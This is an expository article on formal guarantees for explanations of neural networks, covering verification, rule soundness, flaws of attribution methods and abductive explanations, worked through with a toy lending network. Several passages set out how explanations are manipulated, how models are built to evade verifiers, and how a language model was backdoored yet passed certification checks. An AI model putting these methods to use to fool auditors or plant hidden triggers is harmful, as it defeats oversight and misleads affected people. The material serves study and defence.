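# Formal guarantees for explanations of neural networks: what rule extraction and argumentation can prove

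## What would a guarantee about an explanation say?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. A person can read every weight of a trained network and still not know why it produced a loan refusal or flagged a scan. To help with this, an explanation method takes a trained network, and often one input, and returns an account that a person can read, such as a list of the features that mattered most or an if-then rule. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a network that nobody designed to be readable.

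Most explanations of neural networks come without proof. An explanation may be true of the network, true most of the time, or only plausible, and a reader cannot tell which from the explanation alone. A formal guarantee is a proved statement that an explanation is true of the network over a stated set of inputs, either exactly or within a stated error. Researchers have looked for such guarantees in two symbolic traditions. Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules. Argumentation, the branch of AI that studies how claims attack and support one another, can represent the network as a graph of arguments.

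### A network small enough to check by hand

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of units in one direction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Across inputs for which the same units are active (have positive outputs), a ReLU network follows a single linear formula, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

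A hypothetical lender describes each applicant by three numbers between 0 and 1: income x1, repayment record x2 and amount requested x3. Its network has two hidden units and one output.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1)

y = 2·h1 − h2

A classifier is a network whose output people read as a choice among classes. This one approves when y ≥ 0.5 and refuses otherwise. An applicant at (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) gets h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0 and y = 1.4, so the network approves. An applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1) gets h1 = 0.3, h2 = 0.4 and y = 0.2, so the network refuses.

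One way to explain such a network is with feature scores, which attach a number to each input. A simple score is the slope of y with respect to that input at the applicant's position. For the first applicant the slopes are 2, 2 and 0, so the amount requested seems irrelevant. For the second they are 3, 2 and −1, so the scores that are correct for one applicant are wrong for the other.

A rule pairs a condition on the input with a conclusion about the output. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate the network and read in its place. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan) reviews 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning and finds that rule sets and decision trees still dominate. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) groups rules and surrogates together because both can produce an output to compare with the network's.

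Two other forms of explanation refer to the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that the explainer claims produces a particular behaviour. In this example, h1 alone gives the right decision for every applicant with x3 ≤ x1. An argument graph treats h1 as an argument that supports approval and h2 as an argument that attacks approval. In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2020) showed that a whole class of feedforward networks can be read this way, but warned that their size and density still make them hard to understand.

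### A rule that is nearly always right

Suppose an analyst studies the lender's network and proposes the rule "if x1 ≥ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.7, approve". The rule covers a box of volume 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.12. Everywhere in the box, x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0.3, so h1 is active. Applicants who request no more than their income (x3 ≤ x1) have h2 = 0 and y ≥ 0.6, and the network approves them all.

The remaining applicants have x3 > x1, and for them y = 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 − 2. If a, b and c are the distances from the corner (0.6, 0.7, 1) along the three axes, then x1 = 0.6 + a, x2 = 0.7 + b and x3 = 1 − c, which gives y = 0.2 + 3a + 2b + c. The network refuses applicants exactly where 3a + 2b + c < 0.3. That region is a tetrahedron with edges of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3 along the axes, so its volume is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.3 / 6 = 0.00075. The rule is therefore right on 99.375% of its box.

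It is also false, as the applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1) shows. A tester who draws 100 applicants at random from the box has a 53% chance of finding no failures. The failures cluster in one corner, where applicants barely meet both thresholds and ask for close to the maximum, and a lender who shows these applicants the rule misinforms all of them.

Raising the first threshold to 0.7 repairs the rule, and interval arithmetic proves it. The method replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of every later quantity. The smallest possible value of u − v is the smallest u minus the largest v. ReLU never decreases, so a range from l to u becomes one from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u), as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. The steps for the repaired rule are as follows.

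- The inputs are x1 in [0.7, 1], x2 in [0.7, 1] and x3 in [0, 1].
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [0.4, 1], and so does h1.
- x3 − x1 lies in [−1, 0.3], so h2 lies in [0, 0.3].
- y lies in [2 × 0.4 − 0.3, 2 × 1 − 0], which is [0.5, 2].

The lower end meets the threshold of 0.5, so the network approves all of the infinitely many possible applicants in the new box. However, coverage is lower because the box has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.09. With the old threshold of 0.6, the same steps put y in [0.2, 2]. From that range alone, we could conclude only that a failure is possible. Evaluating the network at the corner determines whether one occurs.

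Interval arithmetic is often looser than this because it treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) discusses this weakness as the dependency problem. *InTAct* (2025) gives a short example in which x is between 0 and 1 and the method puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The lender's network avoids the problem because a low x1 both lowers h1 and raises h2, so one applicant can produce the worst case of both. If the output is changed to y = 2·h1 + h2, the problem appears. Over the repaired box, the method now gives an upper bound of 2.3, although no applicant can score above 2. The bound is still correct, but it is too loose to prove that no score exceeds 2.1, even though that is true.

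A verifier is a program that does this kind of work on larger networks. The user supplies a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. The verifier must either show that Q holds of the output whenever P holds of the input, or find an input where P holds and Q fails (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). It may also run out of time or return "unknown". A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete. Stronger verifiers compute tighter bounds and, if these are still not enough, split the region into pieces and bound each one separately. The field's annual competition penalises unsoundness by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer, while a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 and a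 timeout earns none (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### The components of a guarantee

The interval proof specifies a claim, an object, a domain and a strength, and anyone can check it. Many explanations leave at least one of these unspecified.

A rule's claim is plain, but a feature score can often be read in more than one way. The first applicant's score of 0 for x3 could mean that small changes in the amount requested don't change y, which is true at (0.9, 0.8, 0.5). It could also mean that no change in the amount matters, which is false, because raising x3 to 1 lowers y from 1.4 to 1.3. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three published tests of such explanations. One measures how well the scores predict the change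 in output when the input shifts. Another keeps only the highest-scoring features and measures how much of the output remains, and the third deletes those features and measures how much is lost. The paper shows that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It traces the conflict to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open: what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. Those choices must be made before a proof is possible, because they determine the statement to be proved.

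The object of a guarantee is what its claim is about, and it is easy to prove something about the wrong object. For example, a proof that a surrogate tree refuses all low-income applicants applies to the original model only if a further proof links the two. Such links exist for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles an ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. The survey contrasts this with surrogates that only approximate the original model, such as the trees that TREPAN, a 1995 method, extracts from neural networks.

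"The network" can mean either the function on real numbers or the program that runs. The double-precision number nearest to 0.7 is slightly smaller than 0.7. A program that stores an applicant as (0.7, 0.7, 1) therefore computes y = 0.4999999999999998 and refuses the applicant, even though the applicant passes the program's own test for x1 ≥ 0.7. The interval proof is correct for real numbers, but its bound leaves no margin for rounding error. Raising the first threshold to 0.71 would leave a margin of 0.03, which is ample for ordinary rounding.

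Margins do not protect against someone who deliberately exploits the difference. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of the machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed it. As a compromise for borderline cases that nobody engineered, the 2026 competition now requires a counterexample's input to meet the stated constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

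The domain is the set of inputs over which the guarantee holds, and changing it can turn a false rule into a true one. If the lender never accepts requests above 0.7, the analyst's original rule is sound, because h1 is at least 0.3, h2 is at most 0.1, and y is at least 0.5. For images or text, the natural domain would be the inputs the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples, and a proof over those regions does not cover the inputs between them.

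*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for similar openness in research that offers no proofs. It treats every explanation as a surrogate for the network and says researchers should state which questions about the network the surrogate is meant to answer, which inputs it covers, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors.

Guarantees vary in strength. The repaired rule holds for every input in its domain, while a weaker guarantee allows a stated error. The original rule has a guarantee of the weaker kind, because y never drops below 0.2 in its box and so is at most 0.3 below the approval threshold. *Verified SHAP* (2026) proves bounds for SHAP values, a widely used kind of feature score.

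An even weaker guarantee is one that holds only with high probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines one version for a single decision. Some features keep their actual values, the rest are drawn from a stated distribution, and the decision must stay the same with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict version, in which the fixed features settle the decision whatever values the others take. A minimal set of features that meets the strict version is an abductive explanation. The relaxed version is useful because strict explanations can include nearly every feature, and readers then learn very little from them.

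How informative a probability is depends on the distribution used to calculate it. Averaged uniformly over its box, the original rule is right 99.375% of the time. For an applicant at the edge of the box, with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.7, the network approves with probability 0.7 if only the amount requested is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Both figures are exact, but the second is the one that matters to that applicant. When the distribution is unknown and a tester has only samples from it, a guarantee must also include how much confidence the sample justifies in the bound.

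Finally, a guarantee has to be checkable. Anyone who can run the network can test a counterexample. To accept a proof that no counterexample exists, we must either trust large, optimised software or have a certificate that a simpler program can check. The certificate for the repaired rule is short. Where h2 is active, multiplying x1 ≥ 0.7 by 3, x2 ≥ 0.7 by 2 and −x3 ≥ −1 by 1, and adding the results, gives 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 ≥ 2.5, which is y ≥ 0.5. Where h2 is zero, the multipliers 2, 2 and 0 give y ≥ 0.8. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes exporting such multipliers as exact fractions, so that the proof can be checked without trusting the solver that found them.

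Certificates for real networks can be enormous. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shrinks them by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. Checking such a certificate also requires the network's weights, which an outside auditor or a rejected applicant rarely has.

### Soundness, exhaustiveness, fidelity and faithfulness

A sound rule holds for every input in its domain. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). A single input that meets φ but whose output breaks ψ makes the rule false. Soundness here is a property of the rule, which is different from the soundness of the verifier, the program that checks the rule. A sound rule can leave out many cases. For example, the repaired rule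 covers 9% of all possible applicants, while the network approves about 25.8%.

A rule set is exhaustive, in Wurm's definition, if at most one output at each input is compatible with all the rules. Adding "otherwise refuse" to the repaired rule makes the set exhaustive but false, because it refuses (0.6, 1, 0), where the score is 1.2 and the network approves. A set can be both exhaustive and true. For the lender, one such set approves when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25 and 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 ≥ 2.5, and refuses in all other cases. It reproduces every decision but does not fix the number y.

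Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which a rule set or surrogate gives the same output as the network. Suppose a tester spreads applicants evenly over the cube and scores two rule sets, each with "otherwise refuse" as its second rule. The set with the repaired approval rule agrees with the network on 83.2% of applicants. The set with the original, false approval rule agrees on 86.1%, because that rule covers more of the applicants the network approves and is wrong on only 0.075% of the cube. An analyst who picks the set with higher fidelity will therefore choose the unsound approval rule over the sound one.

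The score also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. For surrogates that output probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity through the average squared difference between surrogate and model under a stated distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used to fit the surrogate. Computing fidelity requires the model's outputs but not its weights, which partly explains its popularity. Older papers may use the word "fidelity" differently. Wurm avoids it because authors often use it for agreement with the training data, and a rule set can match the data where the network is wrong.

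A faithful explanation matches the computation inside the network as well as its outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness. They also found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

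The lender's network shows how that assumption can fail. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), and since no input is negative, a second network can compute

y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x3) − ReLU(x1 − x3)

and give every applicant exactly the same score as the first. Now consider the explanation "one unit compares the request with the applicant's income, and takes points away when the request is larger". It is true of the first network. In the second, the only unit that compares the two takes points away when the income is larger. No test of outputs can tell these networks apart, and neither can any proof about outputs.

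Researchers use the word "faithfulness" differently. Subhash and colleagues treat it as the same property as fidelity, while Shanklin and colleagues use it to mean an accurate account of the model's behaviour on a particular input. In the stricter sense, a faithful explanation must correctly describe the model's internal computation, so proving that a rule is sound cannot show that it is faithful if the rule mentions only inputs and outputs. Circuits and argument graphs name the hidden units, so they at least describe the computation, whether correctly or not. Proofs about them do not necessarily show that the description is correct. For instance, the main guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs.

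## What goes wrong when explanations come without guarantees?

The analyst's first rule for the lender was false in one small corner of its box, which a little arithmetic revealed. Explanations of larger networks are rarely checked this way. Researchers have studied the consequences most closely for feature scores, often using LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of an input and fits a linear formula to the results, using the formula's coefficients as the scores. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to each possible combination of the others, filling in the missing ones from a background sample. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

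### No agreed definition of a correct explanation

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) that nobody has defined what a correct answer from methods such as LIME would be. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, doesn't specify which features the method should highlight, so the important features are whatever the algorithm returns. People still read the scores as answers to definite questions, such as whether a symptom goes with a disease, whether a model relies on race, or what an applicant should change to get a loan.

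Suppressor variables show how such readings fail. A suppressor has no association with the target but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, age can be a suppressor when a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to adjust the blood pressure measurement, even though age alone gives no information about who is ill.

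Two fair coin flips can illustrate the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues. Let the target Y and the feature X2 be independent flips, each +1 or −1, and let the other feature be X1 = Y − X2. The model X1 + X2 always equals Y. For a linear model, the common version of SHAP, which treats features as independent, multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's value minus its average. Both weights are 1 and both averages are 0, so each feature's score equals its value.

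| Y | X2 | X1 | Model output | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In half of the cases X2 gets all the credit, although guessing Y from X2 alone would be right only 50% of the time. A version of SHAP that accounts for the dependence between the features still gives X2 half the credit in those cases. Deletion tests also miss the problem, because replacing X2 with its average of 0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 75% (with ties broken at random), so the high score passes as faithful.

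These scores describe the formula X1 + X2 accurately, because raising X2 alone by one raises the output by one. But they are wrong as measures of association with the target, and they mislead anyone looking for something to change in the world, where changing X2 also changes X1 and leaves the output the same. As with the lender's scores, whether they are right depends on what we take them to measure. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations (which look for a small change to the input that would alter the decision) among the methods that give suppressors importance. Simple models have the same problem, as this one does even though its weights, 1 and 1, are visible. Sound rules have it too, because any exact rule set for this model has to mention X2, and a proof about the model alone cannot show that X2 is unrelated to the target.

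Two reasonable definitions of an explanation can also conflict on a single input. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a small program that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 for a review containing "very good", otherwise 0.7 for one containing "nice", otherwise 0.6 for one containing "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9. Under one definition, an explanation lists the words that suffice for the rating, which here are "very" and "good". Under another, which SHAP uses, an explanation divides the rating into contributions averaged over versions of the sentence with words missing. This gives "good" 0.417, "nice" 0.367 and "very" 0.116, so "nice" outranks "very" even though it played no part in the 0.9.

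In the same paper, Camburu and colleagues measure errors on a real network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. One part of the network selects words, and a second part computes the rating from those words alone. They kept only reviews for which they could prove that the unselected words had no effect on the rating. LIME still ranked an unselected word first in 14.79% of the reviews used to test aroma ratings, 4.24% for appearance and 2.92% for palate. SHAP did so in at most 4.74% of reviews. Some of these errors may occur because LIME and SHAP estimate additive contributions rather than search for sufficient words. L2X does search for sufficient words, but it also ranked an unselected word first in up to 12.95% of reviews, though its user has to specify in advance how many words matter.

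### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

Slopes can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, even when the output barely changes. In the lender's network, an applicant at (0.9, 0.8, 0.899) has slopes of 2, 2 and 0 and an output of 1.4, while one at (0.9, 0.8, 0.901) has slopes of 3, 2 and −1 and an output of 1.399. Going by these slopes, the amount requested is irrelevant for the first applicant but harmful for the second.

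In 2019 two groups showed that an attacker can exploit gaps of this kind. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attacked heat maps, which display a score for every pixel of an image. The attacker picks a target heat map and adjusts the image's pixels step by step to bring its heat map closer to the target while keeping the network's output nearly the same. A ReLU network's slopes are constant within each flat piece, so they give this search no direction to follow. The researchers therefore searched on a smoothed copy of the network and then tested the finished image on the original.

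They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a standard image classifier. In one case, changes too small for people to notice gave a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. The predicted class stayed the same in every run, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, altered the model rather than the inputs. LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of real records, and these copies often look unlike any real person's record. The attacker trains a detector to tell the copies from real records, then sends real records to a biased model and copies to a harmless one.

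The experiments used records of 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 US communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models used only race or gender, while the harmless ones used features such as the size of loan payments relative to income. Slack and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

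A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps explain why such attacks work. Real data usually occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Fixing a model's predictions on that surface still leaves its slopes free in the directions that lead away from it. An attacker can therefore give the model almost any slopes without changing its predictions on real data.

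Later defences can prove that an explanation is stable. Dombrowski and colleagues had already offered a partial defence, which computes the explanation from a smoothed version of the network. They proved that when the input moves without changing the output, the direction of the slopes changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and that more smoothing lowers this limit. But the proof covers the smoothed network, not the one that makes the decision.

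Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, bound the slopes of the network itself. Their method carries intervals forward through the network, then backward through the slope calculation. In the lender's network, if each input of the applicant at (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) can vary by 0.05, then x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [0.6, 0.8] and x3 − x1 lies in [−0.5, −0.3]. The first unit therefore stays on and the second stays off, so the slopes are 2, 2 and 0 throughout. Across the repaired rule's whole box, the second unit may be on or off, so the method can only place the slope for the amount requested between −1 and 0.

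Wicker and colleagues also bound the effect of small changes to the weights, and they train networks to keep the bounds tight. Of the training methods they tried, only theirs produced certified networks on all six of their datasets. These certificates establish stability. The applicant's score of 0 for the amount requested is now provably stable, but it still doesn't show that a request of 1 would lower the output. Sensitivity to small changes also affects circuits that researchers find by sampling inputs.

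### What a feature score cannot reveal

Scores can mislead even without an attacker. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, properties that the methods' designers regard as virtues. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline set. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

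A model with a single input x shows the difficulty. Take the input 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the method. Now compare two models:

f(x) = x − 1

g(x) = 1 − x − ReLU(2 − 4x)

Both models give −1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so x scores 1 in both. But near the input, f rises as x increases, while g falls. A person who reads the positive score as advice to increase x will be right about f and wrong about g, and can't tell from the score which model it came from.

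The theorem generalises this to any user who sees the score of one feature and has to decide between two accounts of how the output behaves as that feature varies near the input, for example that it rises or that it falls. For each account, the user has a worst-case probability of deciding correctly, taken over all models that fit the account. The theorem states that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

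The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to join the local behaviour to a simple two-piece function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. Under these assumptions, for any score and any local behaviour, the class contains a model that has both.

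This is a worst-case result, so attribution methods may do better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

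The theorem also does not rule out other ways to answer the question. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and a user can always run the model many more times. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem does not cover if-then rules, because a rule directly describes what the network does over a region.

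### Certifying predictions does not certify explanations

An organisation that certifies only that a model predicts well has not established how the model works. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations can change with the measure of distance used to represent the data, even when performance is similar.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) presents a theorem about checks that use only inputs from the certification data, their true labels and the model's outputs. These checks include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, the share of cases where a model's set of plausible labels contains the right one. The theorem states that a reliable model and a compromised one can get identical results on all such checks, yet differ widely in their explanations and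 in their accuracy after deployment.

The proof adds an input that is always zero in the certification data. This input has no weight in the reliable model and a large weight in the compromised one. The two models therefore make the same predictions on the certification data, but their slopes differ. When the input later becomes nonzero, the compromised model's predictions change. In a synthetic test with a planted weight of 8, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. The extra input could represent an attacker's backdoor trigger or a sensor that reads zero in normal conditions.

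The two models in this simple construction are different functions, so an auditor who thinks to set the extra input to 1 can tell them apart by running them. A verifier that covers the whole input region would also find the difference. The theorem shows that an auditor can't rely on the data at hand, but it doesn't show that an auditor always needs the weights. The two equivalent lender networks in the previous section are a different case, because they agree on every possible input.

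Shakhovska and colleagues then poisoned a simple text classifier that predicts which Telegram messages will be widely forwarded. They planted a rare cue in the training messages of one class, and later added the cue to other messages. With the heaviest poisoning, the classifier misclassified 88% of those messages, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at 0.90, and accuracy on matching test data rose from 0.73 to 0.89. The explanation's drift from its reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but this was still within the study's limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have kept its explanation certificate too.

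In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for the same task. They added a trigger phrase to a fraction of the training messages in one class. When that fraction reached 20%, adding the phrase to messages of the other class made the model misclassify them 99% of the time, compared with 39% without poisoning. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

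The explanation check also missed the trigger. It applied Integrated Gradients to clean messages, which don't contain the trigger, and the method scores only words that are present. The Qwen test therefore supports the claim that prediction checks can miss a backdoor, but it doesn't show that explanation checks will catch one. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a boundary case. They note that they ran each level of poisoning only once, and that the model's explanations varied too much between runs to support a general law.

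### Is proof the right aim?

Heuristic explanations can be useful without proof, especially for debugging. If a heat map highlights a watermark, a developer can remove the watermark and run the model again, and loses some time if the lead was false. But a rejected loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model and has to take the explanation on trust.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept that explanation tools help with debugging, but argue that the field should stop trying to explain opaque models to their users. They propose that experts instead certify a system's performance against established knowledge and real outcomes. The separation theorem is a direct objection to relying on such checks before deployment, because a system with a dormant fault would pass them. Monitoring after deployment could find the fault, but only after it had begun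 to do harm.

Some evidence suggests that practitioners value explanation methods. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used them. Of the respondents, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. But 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The paper also cites earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

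A more serious objection to formal guarantees is that a proof about a badly chosen definition is worth little. SHAP, for example, comes with a proof that only one way of assigning additive scores meets three stated conditions. The proof is correct, but the conditions don't require that the scores let a user work out what happens when a feature changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the scores can fail to do this. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn more generally about metrics that are mathematically precise but meaningless in practice.

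A true and relevant explanation may still not help the person who receives it. If a proof shows that an applicant would have got the loan if they were ten years younger, they cannot act on it. A heat map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found and add nothing about the diagnosis. For these reasons, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test whether explanations improve people's performance on specific tasks. Such tests cannot replace checking whether explanations are correct, though. Haufe and colleagues point out that a wrong explanation can shape a user's beliefs, which the user may then use to judge later explanations.

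Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put definitions and evaluation before new methods. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers matched theirs on 88% of a sample of 25. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing new methods, 11% as formally defining an objective for explanations, and 11% as including user studies. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a similar finding from a review of 381 papers, only 5% of which explicitly focused on deeper evaluation.

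Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has no measure of progress as clear as predictive accuracy was for deep learning. This is their answer to the objection that deep learning itself advanced through improvised methods, with theory following later. They want researchers to prove, where possible, that a method has a precisely defined property, then measure the method's quality automatically on real models, and then test it with people.

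### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, as Haufe and colleagues quote it from the 2021 proposal, requires providers to design high-risk systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately." Deployers are the organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that use the system. The clause doesn't require proof that an interpretation is true of the model, or set a minimum accuracy for one.

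Afroogh and colleagues write that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, established a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and made explainability a matter of compliance. That right doesn't require the explanation to come with a proof. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 8.8% of respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations.

A provider that must explain its decisions, but not to any standard of correctness, has a lot of freedom in what it says. Different methods often give inconsistent explanations of the same decision, and Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can exploit this by presenting whichever explanation suits it. A formal guarantee would limit that freedom if outsiders could check it. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest several ways to give outsiders access when the weights are secret, including audits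 at the vendor's premises and depositing the weights with a third party.

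## What can a verifier already prove about an explanation?

For small classifiers, researchers can already prove that certain features determine a single decision. They search for those features and run a verifier at every step, without extracting rules or building argument graphs. Rule extraction and argumentation have to be judged against what this direct approach achieves.

### Features that settle a decision

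Let f be a classifier, v the input whose class needs explaining, and D the domain. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if f(x) = f(v) for every input x in D that matches v on all the features in S. The set of all features is always sufficient, since only v matches v on every feature. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that if we drop any one of its features, some input in D matches v on the rest and gets a different class.

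Every abductive explanation is therefore a sound rule, but a narrow one, because its condition fixes some features at exact values. The repaired rule for the lender, by contrast, covered ranges of income and repayment record.

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm:

1. Put every feature in S.
2. Free one feature, which means letting it take any value in the domain. Features freed earlier stay free, and all others keep their actual values.
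3. Run the verifier to find out whether the decision can now change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature out of S. If the verifier finds a counterexample, restore the feature.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has had one turn.

The lender's applicant at (1, 1, 0) has the highest income and the best repayment record, and requests the minimum amount. The score is 2, so the network approves. Three queries give the explanation.

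| Feature freed | Score over the free range | Lowest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2·x1 | 0, at (0, 1, 0) | Restore x1 |
| x2 | 2·x2 | 0, at (1, 0, 0) | Restore x2 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | Leave x3 free |

The algorithm returns {x1, x2}. The network approves an applicant with this income and repayment record, whatever amount they request. The two failed queries are also useful because each produced an example of an applicant the network would refuse.

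The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. Freeing more features only adds inputs to the region, so a counterexample that made the algorithm restore a feature remains a counterexample for the rest of the run.

### Minimal explanations and smallest explanations

An abductive explanation is minimal in that none of its features can be removed, but another explanation of the same decision may be smaller. The applicant at (0.4, 0.2, 1) scores −0.6, and the network refuses. If the algorithm frees x1 first, it returns {x2}, because no applicant with a repayment record of 0.2 can score above 0.4. If it frees x2 first, it returns {x1, x3}, because no applicant with an income of 0.4 and a request of 1 can score above 0.2. This longer explanation is also minimal, because neither x1 nor x3 is sufficient alone.

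Proof rules out false explanations, but a provider can still choose among the true ones. The lender could tell this applicant that the repayment record determined the decision, or that the income and the amount requested did. Both explanations can be proved, even though they share no features.

We can find the smallest explanation using blocking sets. A set of features is a blocking set if freeing all of them together lets the decision change. Any sufficient set must fix at least one feature from every blocking set. For this applicant, the minimal blocking sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so the smallest explanation is {x2}, which contains a member of each. This is easy with three features, but the number of subsets doubles with every feature added. The deletion algorithm needs only one query per feature, which is why most researchers settle for minimal explanations.

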